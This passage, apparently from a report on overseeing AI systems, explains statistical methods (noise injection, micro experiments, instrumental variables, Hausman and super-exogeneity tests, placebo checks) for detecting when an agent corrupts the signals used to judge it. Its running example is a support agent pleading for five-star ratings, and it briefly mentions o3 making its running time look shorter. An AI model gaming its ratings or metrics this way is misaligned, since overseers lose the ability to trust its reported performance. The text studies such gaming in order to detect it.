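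A null result can also come from effects that cancel. OPAB compares averages over everyone, so it finds nothing if pleading for a good rating raises half the customers' ratings and lowers the other half's by the same amount. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that in such settings their method can establish an effect but cannot rule one out. Effects cannot cancel in one of the models they study, where a prediction changes the outcome only if it would otherwise have been wrong, and always in the direction of the prediction. For example, a patient who would have recovered may die because a doctor predicted death and chose palliative care. As with the bank's defaults, a positive test in this model would not show that the record is corrupted.

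The researchers tried the test on real data, the Open Bandit Dataset from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. In part of the data, the site had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The researchers dropped the centre items and treated left or right as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. The test found an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny, with a correlation of about 0.004. In repeated samples from the men's data, the test detected it 9% of the time with 10,000 records and 52% with 100,000.

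The demonstration uses real clicks, but position on a page is not really a prediction. The study also has no independent check that the men's data contain an effect and the women's do not. The detection rates come from resampling a dataset in which the full test had already found an effect, so they show how quickly a weak effect becomes undetectable in smaller samples but are not new evidence that it exists.

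### Nudging the support agent

In the ratings example, u is the part of the agent's pressing that does not depend on ratings. Suppose the overseer takes control of it, draws a random number each week, and has the agent press that much more or less than it otherwise would. From the solved equation S = (V + bu) / (1 + bk), the slope of the rating on u is

Cov(S, u) / Var(u) = b / (1 + bk)

For b = 0.5 and k = 1, this slope is 1/3, whereas the regression of ratings on pressing gave −0.25. The nudges also make it possible to distinguish the two worlds that looked the same in the agent's log, because the slope is 1/3 in the world where pressing works and 0 in the other.

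The slope is smaller than b because the agent reacts. An extra unit of u raises the rating, so the agent eases off, and pressing rises by only two thirds of a unit. Dividing the rating's response to u by pressing's response would recover b, which is a standard use of an instrument. The slope alone shows whether the signal responds, because it is zero only if b is zero. But the slope is hard to detect if the agent reacts very strongly. With k = 9, it is only 0.09.

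Weekly nudges would have to be large. If they had a standard deviation of 0.1 on top of the agent's usual variation, two years of data would give a standard error of about 0.7, more than twice the slope itself. Nudging individual conversations is much more practical, since a busy agent may have thousands a week. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, nudges of the same size across 50,000 rated conversations bring the standard error back to 0.045.

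### Randomness the agent already has

An agent built on a language model already acts partly at random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software usually draws one using a pseudo-random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a support agent with four possible next actions: looking up the order (probability 0.64), escalating the case (0.20), asking a clarifying question (0.14) and denying the request (0.02). The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 0.87 and reduces that of escalation to 0.09.

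This randomness could serve as the noise if someone recorded it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a model by Chatzi and colleagues in which each sampled token is a fixed function of the prompt, the language model and an external noise term. That noise term is independent of the customer's satisfaction, as the overseer needs it to be. But it is awkward to use in its raw form, because a conversation involves thousands of draws and most only change the wording.

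In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose a more convenient record. For each conversation, the operator saves one reply the model could have given but did not, along with its probability relative to the reply the customer saw. Each conversation then becomes an experiment with a single participant, which they call a *micro experiment*.

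In the simplest version, the operator draws two replies from the same model with the same prompt, sends one at random and keeps the other as a spare. Many pairs are useless for measuring the effect of pressing, because both replies press the customer or neither does. Athey and colleagues discard these and compare the rest:

effect = (average rating when only the sent reply pressed) − (average rating when only the spare pressed)

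Suppose half the customers are unhappy and would give a rating of 2, or 2.5 if pressed. The other half are happy and would give 4, or 4.5 if pressed. The agent presses unhappy customers 80% of the time and happy ones 20% of the time. In the ordinary log, pressed customers give an average of 2.9 and the others 3.6, so pressing appears to lower ratings by 0.7 points. Among the pairs in which exactly one reply pressed, unhappy and happy customers are equally common in the pressed and unpressed groups. Pressed customers then average 3.5 and the others 3.0, which shows the true effect, an increase of 0.5 points. The overseer does not need to know which customers were unhappy, because chance decided which reply each of them saw.

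When a system chooses between two candidate replies with unequal probabilities, the analyst must give more weight to the ratings of replies that were unlikely to be sent. If nobody logged the probabilities, Athey and colleagues estimate them by rerunning the model on the saved prompt until it has produced the same type of reply r times. The number of runs divided by r is an unbiased estimate of one over the probability. They find that setting r between five and ten adds only a few percent to the variance.

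The reruns must come from the same model, prompt and settings as the original. The analyst can test this by comparing the reruns with the replies actually sent. If 30% of the reruns press the customer, about 30% of the sent replies should too. Agents that use tools are harder to rerun, because the database or web page they consulted may have changed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not bring the old page back, and they recommend logging the full context, each tool call and each result.

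Hydari and Iqbal describe another kind of variation, which occurs without anyone adding it but may not be random. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the model's calculations even when the temperature is zero. Batches are probably larger at busy times, which may also be when customers wait longest and are least satisfied. An overseer who used this variation as the noise could mistake the effect of a long wait for an effect of the agent.

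The method works well only if the agent's behavior varies. If the agent presses for five stars 99% of the time, only about 2% of the pairs differ, and nearly all the data are wasted. Athey and colleagues also warn that the estimate includes the effect of everything that tends to come with the feature. For example, replies that ask for five stars may also be longer and warmer than replies that do not. An overseer can therefore use the estimate to learn whether the agent's choices affect its ratings, but not to learn which sentence to delete.

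### Spillover, slow loops and cost

All of these methods except CheckerBoard compare cases and assume that changing one doesn't affect the others. The support agent's own policy violates this assumption because it reacts to the average of all the agent's ratings. Independent nudges to thousands of conversations nearly cancel out in that average, so the agent barely responds to them. The experiment would accurately measure how pressing affects a single rating, but it would reveal little about the loop that runs through the average. To test that loop, the overseer has to nudge many conversations in the same direction for a week, which leaves far fewer independent observations. Customers who talk to one another cause a similar problem, which the overseer can partly address by nudging whole regions or client companies together.

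Slow loops have much the same effect. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. If customers judge the agent by their last ten conversations, and each conversation gets new noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average noise they experience has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related objection, that the model of Wager and colleagues lets a prediction influence only the next one. Wager and colleagues replied that their calculation needs only an earlier prediction, its noise and a later prediction, however far apart the two predictions are. An overseer can use regression to test whether today's noise affects ratings two months from now, but has to choose the delay in advance or try several, and the effect at any single delay may be small.

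Several loops may also run at once, each involving different people. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a paper on search engine advertising, describes advertisers who change their bids in response to the system and users who become more or less willing to click as ad quality changes. It proposes designing a separate experiment for each group's response and then combining the results. A single burst of noise over a few days would probably detect only the quickest of these responses.

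Wager and colleagues recommend running their detector continuously, so that it can detect new loops when other teams change their software. This is sensible, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an overseer runs an independent test each week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any feedback is 93%. Dividing the threshold by 52 reduces that chance to about 5%, but each test then needs slightly more than twice as many cases for the same power. Gower-Winter and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only once, after all 100,000 cases, but an overseer who waits that long may find a loop only after it has done its damage.

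The methods differ widely in how much they affect the people involved. Saving a spare reply requires a second call to the model and changes nothing for the customer. Adding a little noise to a score changes the treatment of a few people near a cutoff. CheckerBoard deliberately misclassifies cases, and OPAB ignores everything known about a person and flips a coin. That may be harmless for the position of a shirt on a web page, but nobody should choose between curative and palliative care that way. Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that where the effects are subtle and experiments are too costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all unless some other method can detect the effects.

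## Using accidents and outside events when experiments are impossible

An overseer cannot always add noise to an agent's decisions, because the vendor may not allow it or the decisions may matter too much to randomise. But an agent's behaviour also changes by accident, for instance when a server fails or an update reaches one country before another. If the cause of the change is unrelated to everything else that affects the signal, the change can take the place of deliberate noise.

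Suppose a faulty update removes part of the support agent's usual plea for five stars, so that u falls by one unit in some weeks. As with a deliberate nudge of that size, the rating falls by 1/3 and pressing by 2/3. If the update can reach the rating only through pressing, one unit of pressing is worth

b = (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5

The update is an *instrument*, a source of variation that changes the agent's actions and affects the signal in no other way. For any instrument z, the estimate is a ratio of two slopes:

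b = (slope of S on z) / (slope of A on z) = Cov(S, z) / Cov(A, z)

The instrument must change the action, which economists call *relevance*. It must also affect the signal only through the action, which they call the *exclusion restriction*. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, separate the exclusion restriction from *unconfoundedness*, which requires that the instrument arrive as if at random. An overseer can check relevance in the log by regressing A on z. The other two conditions involve satisfaction, which the overseer cannot see, so the overseer has to justify them by arguing from how the system works.

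A small violation can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose an outage lowers u by one unit but also makes customers wait, which directly lowers their ratings by 0.2 points. The rating falls by 0.47 and pressing by 0.53, so the estimated ratio is 0.875 instead of 0.5. If pressing had no effect at all, the same outage would give an estimate of 0.25, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that there was corruption.

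### Which accidents qualify

Outages are easy to find because providers publish them. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT interruptions listed on OpenAI's status page as an instrument for students' use of it, counting the seconds of outage between a student's first and last submission on each question. Analyses using this measure must control for time spent on the question, because students who struggle for longer are more likely to run into an outage. Outages may also coincide with busy days. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that small investors traded 5.6% less during ChatGPT outages, and the result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements.

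An outage that stops the support agent altogether is useless because it leaves no conversations to rate. The failure of one component, such as the one that estimates a customer's mood, is more promising. People may also find ways around an outage. Software developers' output fell sharply after Italy banned ChatGPT but soon recovered, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes the recovery to users who got past the block.

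Rate limits are usually poor instruments. The penetration-testing scanner triggered its own rate limit, so the limit was a result of the agent's behaviour. A limit triggered by other companies' traffic would be better, but only if their busy hours don't coincide with the hours when the agent's own customers are impatient.

In a staggered rollout, some places get a system later than others and serve as a comparison. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares how petitions changed in the early countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks. Access changed the wording of petitions but did not improve their results. The method assumes that petitions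 in all four countries would have followed the same trend without the tool. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, during those eleven weeks, which could have affected its petitions. The researchers got consistent results from a second method that did not rely on Australia alone.

Operators often route conversations at random between two versions of a model. Random routing guarantees unconfoundedness but not exclusion, because a new version that presses harder may also solve more problems. The comparison then measures the effect of the whole version rather than of the pressing alone. If the router sends difficult questions to the stronger model, assignment is not random, so unconfoundedness is not guaranteed either.

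Repeated runs of one model offer a similar comparison. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses the Toolathlon benchmark, in which each model attempted each task three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Ability and difficulty can't explain the difference, because only the random sampling of the model's output varied between attempts. But the comparison does not randomly assign any particular behaviour. An agent may wander from the usual path because its attempt has already gone wrong, which would make the wandering a symptom of the failure.

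An overseer can also compare cases just above and just below a threshold, such as the support agent's mood cutoff. *Performative Power* (2022) cites research that used this approach to measure how an advertisement's position on a search page affects clicks. When two ads with almost equal scores land in different positions, the difference in their clicks is mostly due to position. For the support agent, the comparison can't isolate the effect of pleading for five stars if the same cutoff also alerts a human supervisor.

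### Amazon's recommendations and Zillow's prices

Amazon shows shoppers lists titled "Customers who bought this also bought." A shopper looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Counting every such click as caused by the recommendation would overstate the recommender's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) estimates how many clicks the recommendations caused, using browsing records of 2.1 million people who made 23.4 million visits to Amazon products over nine months.

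Their instrument was a sudden jump in visits to one product. A day qualified if the product's traffic was at least five times its median, five times the previous day's and five times the previous week's average, and if activity met some minimum levels. This gave 4,774 such shocks to 4,126 products. Some of these would have violated exclusion. When an author appears on television, for example, people look for all of the author's books, including those that Amazon recommends beside the new one. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the shocks, about 90% of the total, during which direct traffic to the recommended products, mostly from searches, stayed roughly constant.

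The estimate is again a ratio, of extra recommendation clicks to extra visits, and came to about 3%. Suppose a product normally gets 200 visits and 24 recommendation clicks, and a shock brings 2,000 more visits and 60 more clicks. The ratio is 3%, and 3% of the 200 normal visits is 6, so recommendations caused at most 6 of the normal 24 clicks. Across the real data, the share was also about a quarter, so at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations.

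Visitors who arrive in a shock may differ from ordinary ones. If they come for one item and leave, they click less, and the method underestimates how many ordinary clicks the recommendations cause. Sharma and colleagues found that people with a strong interest in the product's category were somewhat over-represented during shocks, as were ebooks. Their filter also favoured products with less popular recommendations, which lowers the estimate. Leaving out the holiday season made no significant difference. Applied to all of Amazon's recommendations, the result implies that they cause about 8% of traffic. An earlier randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site found that recommendations raised page views by 5% to 9%, which offers some support for the estimate, though the site was different.

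A pricing system can depend on its own output more directly. The property site Zillow publishes an estimate of each home's value, the Zestimate, and revises it using new listings and sales. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used updates to the algorithm as outside shocks, since an update can change a home's estimate when nothing about the home has changed. The estimate significantly affected listing and selling outcomes, and a home's listing or sale soon affected the estimates for that home and comparable ones.

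An update could still violate exclusion if it captured something buyers had already noticed. The researchers therefore built another instrument from comparable homes in other neighbourhoods that the seller was unlikely to know about, because Zillow rarely displayed them on the home's page. Sale prices still depended on the estimate. Yu's *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, which uses 120,482 sales around Philadelphia, also found that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the estimate. Together these studies are good evidence that the signal responds to the algorithm, but they do not show that it is corrupted, because a buyer who follows the estimate still pays a real price.

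### Testing whether the log can be trusted

Instruments are often scarce and their estimates imprecise, so an overseer may prefer the ordinary regression if it is sound. The *Durbin-Wu-Hausman test* compares the two. In its regression form it has three steps:

1. Regress the action A on the instrument z, and keep the residuals v, the part of the action that the instrument does not explain.
2. Regress the signal S on both A and v.
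3. Test whether the coefficient on v differs from zero.

If the regression for the signal includes other explanatory variables, they need to be in both steps. The residuals contain everything other than the instrument that made the agent act, including its reaction to satisfaction. If the residuals help predict the rating in a regression that already includes pressing, pressing must have been correlated with something else that affects ratings, and the ordinary slope is wrong.

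In the ratings example, with all of u recorded as the instrument, the residual is A − (2/3)u = −(2/3)V. Since S = V + 0.5A, the second regression gives

S = 0.5A − 1.5v

The coefficient on v is far from zero, so the overseer should reject the ordinary slope of −0.25. The coefficient on A is the instrumental estimate, 0.5. Cong's worked example in *Durbin–Wu–Hausman test for endogeneity* shows the same pattern in 50 records of rents and house values. The coefficient on the residuals is −0.0016, with a p-value of 0.0002, and the coefficient on house values matches the instrumental estimate exactly. The standard errors differ, so an overseer should take them from the instrumental regression.

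*Including the Instruments in the Regression is the Hausman Test* (Stater and Hoag, 2023) shows a shortcut. When there are as many instruments as suspect variables, adding the instruments themselves to the original regression gives an identical test. In the example, this produces S = −A + u. The coefficient on u gives the correct test result, but the coefficient on A is no longer the effect of pressing.

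A rejection is easy to misread because economists use "endogenous" differently, for an explanatory variable that is correlated with the unexplained part of the outcome. In the two worlds that left identical logs, the test rejects in both, because the agent reacts to satisfaction in both. Only the coefficient on A distinguishes them, since it is 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. Conversely, an agent that pressed at random would pass the test while corrupting its ratings. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Testing Endogeneity with High Dimensional Covariates* that an invalid instrument can also cause a rejection, because the instrumental estimate is then wrong even if the ordinary one is right.

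A non-rejection means little if the instrument is weak. With one instrument and no other variables, the power formula that Guo and colleagues give depends on

ρ × √(n × R²)

where ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the signal and the action, n is the number of records and R² is the share of the action's variation that the instrument explains. With 1,000 records, an R² of 1% and a substantial ρ of 0.5, the test detects the problem only about 35% of the time. An 80% chance requires about 3,100 records. If the instrument explains nothing, the test rejects 5% of the time whether or not there is a problem. Doko Tchatoka and Dufour (2017), in *Exogeneity tests, incomplete models, weak identification and non-Gaussian distributions*, prove that such tests have no power when nothing is identified, though a single strong instrument can be enough to restore some.

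### Weak instruments

The estimate is calculated by dividing by the slope of the action on the instrument. When that slope is near zero, small errors in it can change the result a lot. The usual check is the first-stage F statistic, which for one instrument is the square of the ratio of the slope to its standard error. Textbooks advise caution when F is below 10, and in the example with 1,000 records it is about 10.

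Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, showed that this threshold can leave the false positive rate above 5%, contrary to what many researchers think. To keep it at 5% in the worst case, F must exceed 104.7, or the estimate must be 3.43 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Among results from 57 economics papers that had passed the usual thresholds, at least half lost significance under either correction. A finer correction that varies with F left almost four fifths significant.

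Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, think the worst case is too unlikely to matter. They find that with a single instrument, however weak, the usual 5% test gives false positives less than 10% of the time as long as ρ is between −0.76 and 0.76. In three well-known studies, ρ never exceeded 0.47 in absolute value. They also warn that discarding results with a low F makes the remaining ones more misleading.

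Their argument is persuasive for studies of schooling or family size, but less so for agents, whose actions may be mostly a reaction to the signal. In the ratings example, with a weak instrument, ρ is about −k/√(k² + 1). This is −0.71 for k = 1, which is within their range, but −0.95 for an agent that reacts three times as strongly (k = 3), which is outside it.

An overseer can use the *Anderson-Rubin test* to avoid the dispute, because it works however weak the instrument is. To test a proposed effect b₀, the overseer computes S − b₀A and regresses it on the instrument. If b₀ is right, only satisfaction is left, and the slope should be zero. To test only whether the signal responds to the agent, the overseer sets b₀ = 0 and regresses the signal itself on the instrument, which doesn't require dividing by a small number.

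A large number of records can also make an instrument look stronger than it is. An outage that affects 10,000 conversations is closer to one event than to 10,000 independent ones. Lal and colleagues reanalysed 70 instrumental designs from political science and found that researchers often overstated the strength of their instruments by ignoring such clustering. The instrumental estimate was larger than the ordinary one in 68 of the 70 designs, and at least five times as large in 24. The gap grew as instruments got weaker in observational studies, but hardly at all in experiments, which suggests that weak instruments magnified violations of exclusion or unconfoundedness. For example, if the outage that annoyed customers had lowered u by only half a unit, the same annoyance would have produced an estimate of 1.5, three times the true effect.

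### When two instruments disagree

With two instruments, the overseer can estimate the same effect twice and check whether the estimates agree. The standard *overidentification test*, named after Sargan and Hansen, uses all the instruments together to compute one estimate, b̂, then regresses the remainder, S − b̂A, on all the instruments. If the instruments are valid, n × R² from this regression should be small. With two instruments and one action, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

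If the faulty update gives 0.5 and the outage gives 0.875, the test will reject given enough data, but it cannot show which instrument is at fault. It also cannot detect a flaw that the instruments share. Two outages that kept customers waiting would each give 0.875 and pass the test. An overseer should therefore look for instruments that could fail in different ways.

Valid instruments can disagree too, if the effect varies between cases. Suppose one unit of pressing adds 0.8 points for unhappy customers and 0.2 for happy ones, and the two groups are equally large. A new template that adds the same pressure to every conversation gives the average effect, 0.5. A failure of the mood detector might instead reduce pressing by 0.9 units for unhappy customers and 0.1 for happy ones. The estimate is then

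(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.74

Each answer is correct for the conversations that the instrument changed. Economists call such an answer a *local average treatment effect*. When the treatment is all or nothing, this is the average effect among *compliers*, who take the treatment because of the instrument. In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), for example, the compliers are the students in a coding class who used GPT-4 because the researchers had given them access.

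The interpretation also requires *monotonicity*, meaning the instrument pushes everyone in the same direction. If the failed detector reduced pressing on unhappy customers by 0.9 but increased it on happy ones by 0.5, the formula would give 1.55, about twice the largest effect on any customer. An overseer should therefore check which conversations an accident changed, and in which direction, before applying the estimate to the rest.

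### Placebo checks

An overseer cannot prove exclusion but can look for signs that it fails. A *placebo check* applies the same analysis where the agent could have had no effect, so any effect it finds must come from something else. For the outage that kept customers waiting, the overseer could check the ratings of customers served by human staff. If those customers also waited and their ratings fell by 0.2, the outage affects ratings directly. Subtracting this drop from the agent's 0.47 changes the estimate to (0.47 − 0.2) / 0.53, or about 0.5, which is the true effect. This correction works only if both groups disliked the wait equally. The check also needs enough data, because with a standard error above about 0.07 the overseer would have less than an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

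Another check is to test for an effect in a period before the agent was in use. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studies developers on GitHub who adopted the coding agent Claude Code. When the analysis used false adoption dates twelve months early, the estimated effects on every outcome were close to zero, with little uncertainty. This counts against the idea that adopters were already on a different path a year before. But a developer might adopt the agent because of a new project that would have changed their work anyway, and the paper acknowledges that none of its checks can rule this out. It suggests regional rollouts, price changes or eligibility cutoffs as instruments that could rule it out.

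A third kind of check is to examine people who were exposed to the instrument but did not take up the treatment. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, researchers gave randomly chosen customer-service workers access to an AI assistant and used access as an instrument for whether they used it. Access might have affected workers in other ways, for instance by making them feel watched, so the researchers examined workers who had access but never used the assistant. They found no significant effect on the main outcomes. This is reassuring, although workers who ignore a new tool may also be the least likely to be affected by having access to it.

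A placebo check can also fail because the agent affects more than the overseer assumed. In another Alibaba experiment, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an AI agent could handle only some kinds of chat. Service became faster but worse on those chats, while on the other chats it became both faster and better. A change in the number of chats that workers handled at once did not explain the improvement on the other chats. An overseer who had chosen these other chats as a placebo might have rejected a sound experiment, or subtracted part of the agent's real effect as if it were background. A customer's opening message is a safer placebo, at least for new customers, because they write it before the agent has replied.

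## What the Lucas critique says, and how to test for it

An overseer who has worked out how ratings relate to satisfaction might use that relationship to predict how a new version of the agent will do. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas explained why such predictions can fail even when the original estimate was good. A fitted relationship reflects how people responded to the policy at the time. If the policy changes, people respond differently, and the relationship changes too.

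One of Lucas's examples was consumer spending. Suppose households base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, and about a third of each unexpected change in income has usually turned out to be permanent. When income rises by a dollar, households can't tell whether the rise will last, so they spend roughly 33 cents more. An economist who regresses spending on income will find this figure. If the government then introduces a permanent tax cut worth a dollar a year, households that believe it will last raise their spending by nearly a dollar at once. If the cut is for one year only, they spend a few cents and save the rest. The 33-cent estimate is wrong in both cases, even though it described the old data accurately and households' preferences haven't changed.

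At about the same time, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when the authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law, as this is now known, concerns measures that someone is trying to move, and it gives no particular reason for the breakdown. Lucas's argument applies to any change of policy, even if nobody is trying to move a measure, as in the tax example. It also explains why the relationship changes, so someone who knew the households' preferences could calculate the new one. Goodhart's law, however, covers cases in which nobody forms expectations, such as the program o3 wrote that made its own running time look shorter.

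In the ratings example, the relationship that matters to the overseer is the slope of satisfaction on ratings, or how much extra satisfaction one extra rating point implies. If the agent presses at all, the solved equations give

slope of V on S = Cov(V, S) / Var(S) = (1 + bk) / (1 + b²)

With b = 0.5, the slope depends on the agent's policy as follows:

| Agent's policy | Satisfaction implied by one extra rating point |
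|---|---|
| Never presses | 1 |
| Presses at random (k = 0) | 0.8 |
| Presses at random and also reacts to ratings (k = 1) | 1.2 |

Random pressing adds noise to the ratings, so part of any extra point probably comes from the pressing. An agent that reacts to its ratings also makes them vary less, so each point corresponds to a larger change in satisfaction. Suppose the overseer estimated the slope while the agent pressed at random, and an update then made the agent react to its ratings. If the rating falls by one point, the overseer will infer that satisfaction fell by 0.8, when the best estimate is now 1.2. Checking the correlation between ratings and satisfaction would not reveal the problem, because it is 0.89 under both policies.

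The customers in this example behave the same way throughout, and only the agent's policy changes. Real customers may learn to ignore an agent that always pleads for five stars, which would lower b itself. That would be closer to Lucas's argument, in which households change their behavior when policy changes.

### Three kinds of exogeneity

In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced definitions that make the critique testable. Let y be an outcome, such as the rating, and z a policy variable, such as pressing. Leaving out past values, their joint distribution splits into two parts:

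D(y, z) = D(y | z; φ₁) × D(z; φ₂)

The parameters φ₁ describe how the outcome depends on the policy variable, and φ₂ describe how the policy variable itself comes about.

The policy variable is *weakly exogenous* for an effect if an analyst can learn the effect from φ₁ alone and φ₂ places no restriction on φ₁. This is enough for estimating the effect from past data. The variable is *strongly exogenous* if it is weakly exogenous and past outcomes do not help to predict it, which is useful for forecasting several periods ahead. It is *super exogenous* if it is weakly exogenous and φ₁ stays the same when φ₂ changes. Predicting the result of a new policy requires super exogeneity. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) discusses all three as conditions for reliable policy analysis.

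If an agent presses at random and customers do not adapt, pressing satisfies all three definitions. The regression of ratings on pressing then gives the true effect, 0.5, and still gives it if the agent starts to press more. If the agent reacts to last week's rating, and satisfaction does not carry over between weeks, pressing is weakly but not strongly exogenous, because past ratings predict it. If the agent reacts within the same week, with k = 1, pressing is not even weakly exogenous.

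No relationship holds under every possible change, so super exogeneity always refers to a stated class of changes. For example, the effect of pressing might stay the same after the agent gets a new greeting but change after it starts offering refunds in exchange for five stars.

### Looking for the same shift in two places

Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, show what happens to the outcome equation when the regression slope γ differs from the true effect β. If m is the average of the policy variable under the current policy, then

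y = constant + γz + (β − γ)m + error

As long as m stays the same, the term (β − γ)m is part of the constant and nobody notices it. If a new policy moves m by λ, the constant changes by (β − γ)λ. With k = 1, the γ estimated from the support agent's log is −0.25, while β is 0.5. If an update raises average pressing by one unit, the equation fitted to the log predicts that ratings will fall by 0.25, but they rise by 0.5 because the constant has risen by 0.75.

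The test has two stages:

1. Model the policy variable from past data and find the dates at which it shifted.
2. Add markers for those dates to the outcome equation, and test whether they are jointly significant.

If the policy variable is super exogenous, it already accounts for the effect of its own shifts, and the markers should add nothing. Engle and Hendry proposed a version of this test in 1993. They modelled the changing mean and variance of the policy variable and added those to the outcome equation. Hendry and Santos automated the search for the dates of shifts. Their method creates a marker for every observation, tries half of the markers at a time, and keeps the significant ones. With 100 observations and a 1% threshold, it keeps about one marker by chance when there are no shifts.

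*Evaluating Forecasts, Narratives and Policy using a Test of Invariance* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2017) replaced these with step markers, which switch at one date and stay switched. A lasting shift needs only one step marker, whereas the older method may need twenty markers. The table shows how often each method detected a failure of super exogeneity in simulations with 100 observations, the last 20 after a shift. The regression slope was 2, and the true effect was 1 in the "large gap" columns and 1.75 in the "small gap" columns.

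| Shift in policy variable (standard deviations) | Large gap, single-date markers | Large gap, step markers | Small gap, single-date markers | Small gap, step markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 3% | 36% |
| 3 | 72% | 100% | 11% | 59% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 42% | 71% |

Step markers did better throughout, even though Castle and colleagues used a stricter threshold at the second stage (1% instead of 2.5%). When super exogeneity held, their test rejected it in about 1% of simulations, as it should. However, the simulated shift was a single lasting step, which suits step markers best.

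An overseer usually knows when an update happened and doesn't have to search for the date. In the small-gap simulations, knowing the date raised the detection rate from 13% to 27% for a shift of one standard deviation, and from 60% to 77% for two. Both searches used a 1% threshold at the first stage, which detects small gaps more often than the 2.5% threshold used for the table. For the support agent with the jump of 0.75, about 18 weeks of records on each side of a known update give an 80% chance of detection.

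As with the Durbin-Wu-Hausman test, a rejection does not by itself show corruption. Suppose pressing has no effect on ratings but the log looks the same. The log still predicts that one more unit of pressing will lower ratings by 0.25, when in fact they will not change, so with enough data the test rejects in this case too. A rejection means only that the overseer cannot apply the logged relationship to a new policy. The change in average ratings is more informative, provided the update affected ratings only through pressing, because it is 0.5 if pressing affects ratings and zero if it does not.

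These tests also rarely detect some large changes. Hendry and Santos simulated a two-variable system and drastically changed all its coefficients while keeping the long-run averages the same. A standard test at the 1% level detected the change less than 13% of the time. When they changed only the constants, by five standard deviations of the random errors, the same test nearly always detected it, even if the change lasted for a single period. An update that makes the support agent react more strongly to its ratings is similarly hard to detect if average pressing and average satisfaction stay the same, because the average rating then stays the same too and the step markers have no shift to detect. For such cases, Castle and colleagues suggest multiplying the step markers by the policy variable to detect a change in slope.

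### Does the critique matter in practice?

Few economists dispute the logic of Lucas's argument, but many have failed to find the effects it predicts in data. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) cites a 1995 paper by Neil Ericsson and John Irons for the growing evidence that these effects are absent in practice. Hendry and Santos also found little sign of them in Britain's demand for money between 1964 and 1989, a period that included an oil crisis and high inflation. Their method found ten shifts in spending, inflation and interest rates, which were jointly insignificant in the equation for money demand. With a looser threshold, it found 37 shifts, and the test just rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level. Hendry and Santos regard this as minimal evidence against super exogeneity, partly because including markers for so many shifts left few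 observations to test with.

Hendry suggests why a fitted relationship can survive a change of policy. Large unexpected shifts ruin forecasts based on an economic model, and simple rules, such as expecting next quarter's inflation to equal this quarter's, often do better. Sensible people may therefore use simple rules, and a change of policy alters the forecasts such a rule produces but not the rule itself. This seems plausible for households that pay little attention to the central bank, but less plausible for a bond trader.

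But a failure to reject is weak evidence when the test would probably have missed the effect anyway. In the same paper, Hendry simulated a two-variable economy in which three of the four coefficients linking one period to the next changed sign halfway through 120 observations. The tests detected the change less than 25% of the time. Hendry concludes that such changes are hard to find and that changes in averages cause most forecast failures. But the low detection rate also weakens the case that the critique rarely matters, because these tests tend to miss changed responses to policy. Jesper Lindé raised a similar objection in 2001, based on simulations in which super exogeneity tests performed poorly in samples as small as those economists usually have.

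Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified another reason for the missing evidence. The usual *Chow test* checks whether separate equations for the periods before and after a change fit the data much better than a single equation for both. It assumes that the unexplained part of the outcome varies equally in both periods. Lubik and Surico point out that a policy change can alter this variation too, which makes the test less likely to detect a real change in the equation.

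To show this, they simulated an American economy whose central bank changes its policy in roughly the way the Federal Reserve did around 1980. Before the change, the bank raised its interest rate by 0.4 points for each point of inflation, and afterwards by 1.5 points. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in the fitted equations came from policy. They ran 20,000 simulations, with 82 quarters before the change and 61 after it. The unexplained part of inflation varied less than half as much after the change. The Chow test detected a change in the inflation equation 9% of the time and in the output equation 3% of the time, which is below its 5% false alarm rate. A version of the test that allows the variation to differ between the two periods raised these figures to 45% and 17%. With 150 quarters in each period, this version detected the change in the inflation equation 78% of the time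 but nearly always missed the one in the output equation.

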